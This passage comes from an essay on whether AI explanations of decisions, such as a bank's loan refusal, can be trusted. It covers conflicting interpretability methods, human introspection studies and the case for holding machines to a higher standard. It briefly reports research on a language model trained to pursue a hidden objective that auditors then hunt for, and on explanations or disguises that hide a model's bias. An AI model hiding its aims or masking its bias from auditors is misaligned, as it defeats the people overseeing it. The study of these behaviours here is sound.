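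They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. The samples are small, but the participants use these methods at work. An applicant could reasonably object if the explanation in her letter depended on an employee's preferred method.

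Mahale found a similar problem inside GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find the circuit responsible, an analyst has to decide, among other things, how to switch parts of the network off, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

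A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, giving the layers where most of the circuit lay and how widely it was spread. Two analysts who each picked one of these combinations of settings at random would have filed different statements 73.2% of the time. Of all the circuits, 47.9% lay mainly in early layers and 43.6% mainly in late ones.

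| What Mahale held constant | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| How analysts switch parts off | 70.1% |
| How they measure success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| The same, but with randomly chosen circuits | 38.2% |

The 73.2% figure overstates the problem, because much of it comes from differences in circuit size, which analysts could standardise or at least report. The last two rows show that the circuits carry some information, since random circuits would disagree more often. But 27.1% is a high rate of disagreement about something as basic as where in the network the computation happens.

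This is one author's preprint about one small model and one task. Over half of the combinations produced no circuit, and the rest relied heavily on one measure of success. Mahale has planned a second study on another model, Pythia-160m, but hasn't run it yet. Anthropic's researchers build their attribution graphs from different components, so nobody knows whether those graphs would be more stable.

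Mahale also proposes a rule that regulators could use now. A company would list every reasonable way of doing the analysis and file a statement only if a large majority of those analyses supported it. The GPT-2 statements fail even at 80%, the loosest threshold Mahale considered, because only 41.1% of the analyses supported the most common statement.

### Immature methods or different questions

This disagreement may exist because the field is young. If so, better methods will eventually agree, much as early thermometers gave different readings until people settled on a scale. The failures of Guided Backpropagation fit this view, because a simple test exposed flaws in a method many people had trusted.

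The other explanation is that several accounts are true because they answer different questions. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. Some measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, which assumes that the explanation is already in the model. Others explain an input only by comparison with a reference. Mattioli and colleagues think that comparing such methods may be meaningless. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed seem to have had a similar suspicion, since 24 of the 25 said that the numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable.

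One way to choose between these readings is to state the question exactly and see whether the disagreement disappears. It often does for feature attribution. In the example of the hypothetical lender, the shares differed only because the comparison differed.

The disagreement is harder to explain away for circuits. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped this task in 2022, found earlier parts that detect the repeated name and later parts that copy the other one, so "early" and "late" may describe two stages of one process. But Mahale found that the circuits succeeded or failed together 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. They therefore can't all be the same mechanism in different words. Either the methods are still poor, or the usual criteria for a good circuit allow many incompatible answers, which Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed is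 possible.

Several accounts of the loan decision can be true, but others are still false. The bank's tests showed that more time in the job would hardly have helped the applicant, so "You would probably have been approved if you had been in your job longer" is false, whichever method suggested it. But it is hard to show that an explanation is false if the bank can always say it answered a different question, so the letter should state the question as well as the answer.

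### Whether recipients notice

A false account does less harm if the people who receive it are sceptical. A study of 859 UK adults by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin suggests they may not be. In the study, described in UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants imagined losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

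| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

If the ruling was right, fewer appeals are a good thing. But the study compared explanations with no explanation, so it can't show whether a false one would have reassured people just as well. It might have, because explanations in the study raised trust mostly by making people feel respected, and a well-written false explanation could do that too. The participants were also only imagining a case, and people who had really lost one might read more critically.

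In "The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems" (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues gave people food recommendations with a real explanation, an explanation that contained no information, or no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, although only 30 people took part. In "How do I fool you?" (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people with legal training misleading explanations of a biased model for bail decisions. The explanations cited factors correlated with race instead of race itself, and they made people more willing to trust the model.

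Readable models don't fully solve this either. A scorecard lets the applicant check the sum, but this helps only if she does so. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Known causes and independent teams

The most direct way to test whether experts can tell true accounts from false ones would be a blind trial. One group would train several loan models and plant a different cause of refusal in each, such as a penalty for missed payments, a penalty that applies only to people who have also moved recently, or a hidden use of ethnic origin inferred from names. It would plant nothing in some models, to count false alarms, and disguise others using Slack and colleagues' method. Independent teams would then receive the models and a list of refused applicants,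 and say what caused each refusal. If the teams agreed with each other and identified the planted causes, courts and regulators would have good reason to rely on such explanations. Agreement on the wrong causes would show that consensus among experts is much weaker evidence than it seems.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three succeeded, using the model's internal features, its behaviour and its training data. The fourth, which like most outside auditors could only send the model questions, failed. The result is encouraging for investigators with full access, but the teams were looking for a general tendency, which leaves traces in many outputs, and the cause of a single refusal could be harder to find.

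The bank could run a simple version of this test itself. It could add an instruction to the system prompt of a test copy, such as to take ten points off anyone who works in a restaurant, and ask the employees who write its refusal letters to explain the resulting scores without seeing the prompt. If they blamed missed payments or a short time in the job, the bank would know not to trust the method behind its letters. If they identified the instruction, that would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a written instruction is probably easier to find than something the model learned in training.

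## Whether machines owe a fuller account than people do

If the loan officer had refused the applicant without using software, she would have received a few sentences of reasons, and nobody would have asked for an account of the officer's brain activity. The same is true of judges and doctors. Anyone who wants the bank to trace the computation behind a score of 54 has to explain why the applicant is owed more when a machine decides.

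### The same kind of reasons from both

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, argues that people can usually explain a decision adequately without describing what happened in their brains. It borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between physical explanations, which cite matter and forces, design explanations, which cite how the parts of a system work together, and intentional explanations, which cite beliefs and desires. In the paper's example, Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. These reasons explain her decision without mentioning neurons, and a list of her brain states would be useless to a friend who wondered why she stayed in.

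Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form as Mary's but with more at stake, so people rightly expect officials to give reasons of this kind. Software that takes over such decisions should meet the same standard. It could do so by disclosing how much weight each factor had, or what change would have altered the result. The bank would meet the standard by writing that the missed payments made the most difference, and it would not owe an attribution graph.

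Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but object to the form some people want it to take. In 2018, a House of Lords committee said that no system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be in use unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation". It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in some fields, even if those systems are less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers can't meet that standard either, and that it could keep good systems out of the fields that need them most, a concern Alex John London raises about medicine. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would accept stricter rules for machines that become far more accurate and less biased than people.

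Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks this argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, people are mistaken to want it to be more transparent. Hill attacks the second, and it does look weak, since a bank whose officers and software are equally unable to give true reasons has a problem with both. The first premise depends on how well people explain themselves, which psychologists have tested.

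### What people say about their own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the best-known evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually all denied that it had affected their choice.

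An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described in the same paper, is closer to a loan decision. Women read a long file about a job applicant, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades, was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers could work out the real effects by comparing readers who had seen different versions. A second group never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect them.

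The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers' reports were much closer to the guesses of people who had never seen the file than to what had really influenced the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who are asked for their reasons mostly judge which causes sound plausible. The readers were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence because everyone knows that grades bear on it. A loan officer with a written lending policy might often be right for the same reason, but so would anyone else who had read the policy. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report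 shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might know that she took the last pair because it seemed softest, without knowing why it seemed softest. Similarly, a loan officer could truthfully say that an applicant seemed unreliable without knowing that the applicant's accent was the cause.

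### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment shows an influence only across a group and can't identify which shoppers were wrong about themselves. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

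*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but nobody was carrying forward. Participants chose a face and were sometimes handed a different one. They noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even including those they mentioned only afterwards. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, and raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the face they were handed had. A few gave reasons that could only fit the original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

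Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size varies widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computer version in Singapore. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested 119 people on decisions like picking someone out of a line-up, and *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compared neutral with sad faces. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report the highest rate of swaps noticed at once or later, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*.

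| Choice | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, original experiment | 13% | At most 26% |
| Faces, Singapore | 16.9% | |
| Identifying a person | 18.9% | 60.9% |
| Neutral faces | | 34.4% |
| Sad faces | | 17.8% |
| Faces, Grassi and colleagues | 59.8% | 71.7% |
| Colour photographs, Grassi and colleagues | 56.4% | 92.1% |

People may be more likely to notice a swap when the items are familiar. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents immediately noticed only about 10% of swaps, but children choosing between toys noticed 51% to 63%.

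Grassi and colleagues suspected that many participants notice a swap and say nothing. They ran the task on a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, they asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned when the pictures were colour photographs, and 29% when they were faces. In both experiments, their pupils had widened at the swaps they didn't mention. Ten of the 41 people who saw the colour photographs never objected, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

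This seriously challenges the claim that people don't know what they chose, although it may not carry over to the original card trick, and some participants may have worked out afterwards which pictures must have been swapped. But it does little to restore confidence in the reasons people give, because eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, which they hadn't chosen. An officer who gives an applicant a made-up reason misleads the applicant just as much whether or not the officer believes it.

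The experiments with faces and stockings involved quick choices with little at stake, whereas a loan officer has a file, a policy and perhaps notes. They therefore support the first premise of the double-standard argument only in part. People often give the wrong reasons for a choice when the real influence is something they wouldn't count as a reason, but we can't infer from these experiments how often loan officers do so. The public probably still trusts loan officers too much. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

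### Reasons to ask more of machines

In "Algorithmic and Human Decision Making" (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. Their first example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The explanation that helps prevent another crash is that the designers had let the aircraft's software depend heavily on one sensor, which failed. An intentional explanation, that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, is useless for that purpose.

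They accept that people sometimes need design explanations too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed wish to offend. But scientists often can't give such explanations for people. Engineers built the software and can examine and change it, so they are more responsible for what it does.

Their second argument concerns networks whose internal features have no human meaning. An image recogniser might depend on an arithmetical combination of pixels that matches nothing people would call a belief or a reason. Any account in everyday terms would then be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful.

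The Lion Air example is a better argument for consulting design documents and sensor records than for tracing a neural network, since investigators could learn about the single sensor from the aircraft's plans. The second argument shows that a reason in everyday terms may be unavailable, but not that there is a better explanation inside the network. Telling the applicant how many layers the bank's model has would explain nothing. Her missed payments, unlike a combination of pixels, mean something to her, and the bank can test their effect without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

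Another reply is that an applicant can question a person, and an employer can punish one who lies. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists because people have motives to misbehave, and machines don't need such incentives. But the bank has motives too. An article on Verfassungsblog about administrative decisions more usefully responds to the same concern by arguing for the human standard of explanation, partly because the agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, however it was produced, and people can question the agency in ordinary language. Responsibility therefore supports having an employee who knows enough about the refusal to answer for it. It also supports holding the bank to the reasons it had at the time, as courts already do with officials, and neither measure requires a diagram of the model's features.

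A flaw in a model can also affect more people than the same flaw in one person. Suppose the bank has twenty loan officers, and one of them marks down applicants with foreign names. That officer handles about one application in twenty, but a model with the same flaw handles all of them. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, so the standard of explanation should depend on the stakes, not on whether a machine made the decision. They are right about the principle, but it means that a widely used model should be held to a high-stakes standard even if each loan is small.

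Scale is mainly a reason to test the model on thousands of files and keep records, so that the bank can find everyone a flaw has affected. It is a weaker reason to trace one applicant's score. It does make some research into the model's internals worthwhile, however. If researchers established that the model infers ethnic origin from names, the finding could matter for every application, while an equally laborious study of one officer's brain would concern only that officer.

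The best reason to ask more of machines is that the bank can record, copy and rerun them. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't have the same shopper choose again, with no memory of the first choice, from stockings laid out in a different order. The bank did the equivalent when it reran the model on the applicant's file with and without the missed payments. If the bank has kept the file and the model, this takes little work, so it is fair to require it.

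Zerilli and colleagues could accept that requirement. The rerun gives the kind of reason they recommend, a factor and how much it mattered, along with evidence that no officer could supply. The bank can therefore owe the applicant the same kind of explanation an officer would, but with better proof.

The argument from reruns doesn't yet extend to internal explanations, because those take far more effort and careful analysts still get conflicting results. It could if the methods improve. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that people have a right to privacy, which machines lack. Even if scientists could read a loan officer's thoughts, there would be good reason not to let the bank's customers read them.

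### Predicting the next decision

Researchers could compare people's explanations with models' by testing how well each explanation predicts what the person or model does next. If a loan officer says she refused an application because of missed payments, a reader should be able to predict her decision on a similar application with no missed payments.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Raters see a model's answer to one question and guess whether it will answer yes or no to a related one. They then guess again after reading the model's explanation. Any improvement in their guesses measures how much they learned from the explanation.

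*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes close to Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether a report beats an outsider's guess. The researchers had other models predict how a model would answer altered questions, given either its own explanation of its original answer or an explanation of the same answer by a model from a different family. The model's own explanation led to better predictions in all five families tested. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a job, but for different reasons. They disagreed when the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time in the job. All five predictors got the new answer right when given the explanation from the model they were predicting, and wrong when given the other model's.

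That is better than the readers of the job file managed, although the tasks differ too much to compare directly. An explanation can also predict well without being faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one would help anyone predict its answers to other sums, even though it doesn't add that way.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own prediction, then checked whether it changed. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. But an eloquent explanation is a poor guide to a model's reliability. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged authors' ages and later had to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations. It had also been the least accurate and the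 most confident when judging independently without knowing the answer.

These experiments tested only models' explanations. To compare people and models directly, researchers could give loan officers and a model the same files, ask both for decisions and reasons, and have outsiders predict their decisions on altered files. Some outsiders would see the decision-maker's own reasons, and others would see the reasons a colleague or another model gave for the same decision. If the officers' own reasons helped no more than a colleague's, they would be hard to defend as the standard for machines. If they helped much more than the model's, asking the bank for further evidence about its model would only bring the machine up to the human standard. Even if the officers' and the model's reasons helped equally, the bank could rerun the model on the applicant's original file, which it couldn't do with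 the officer.
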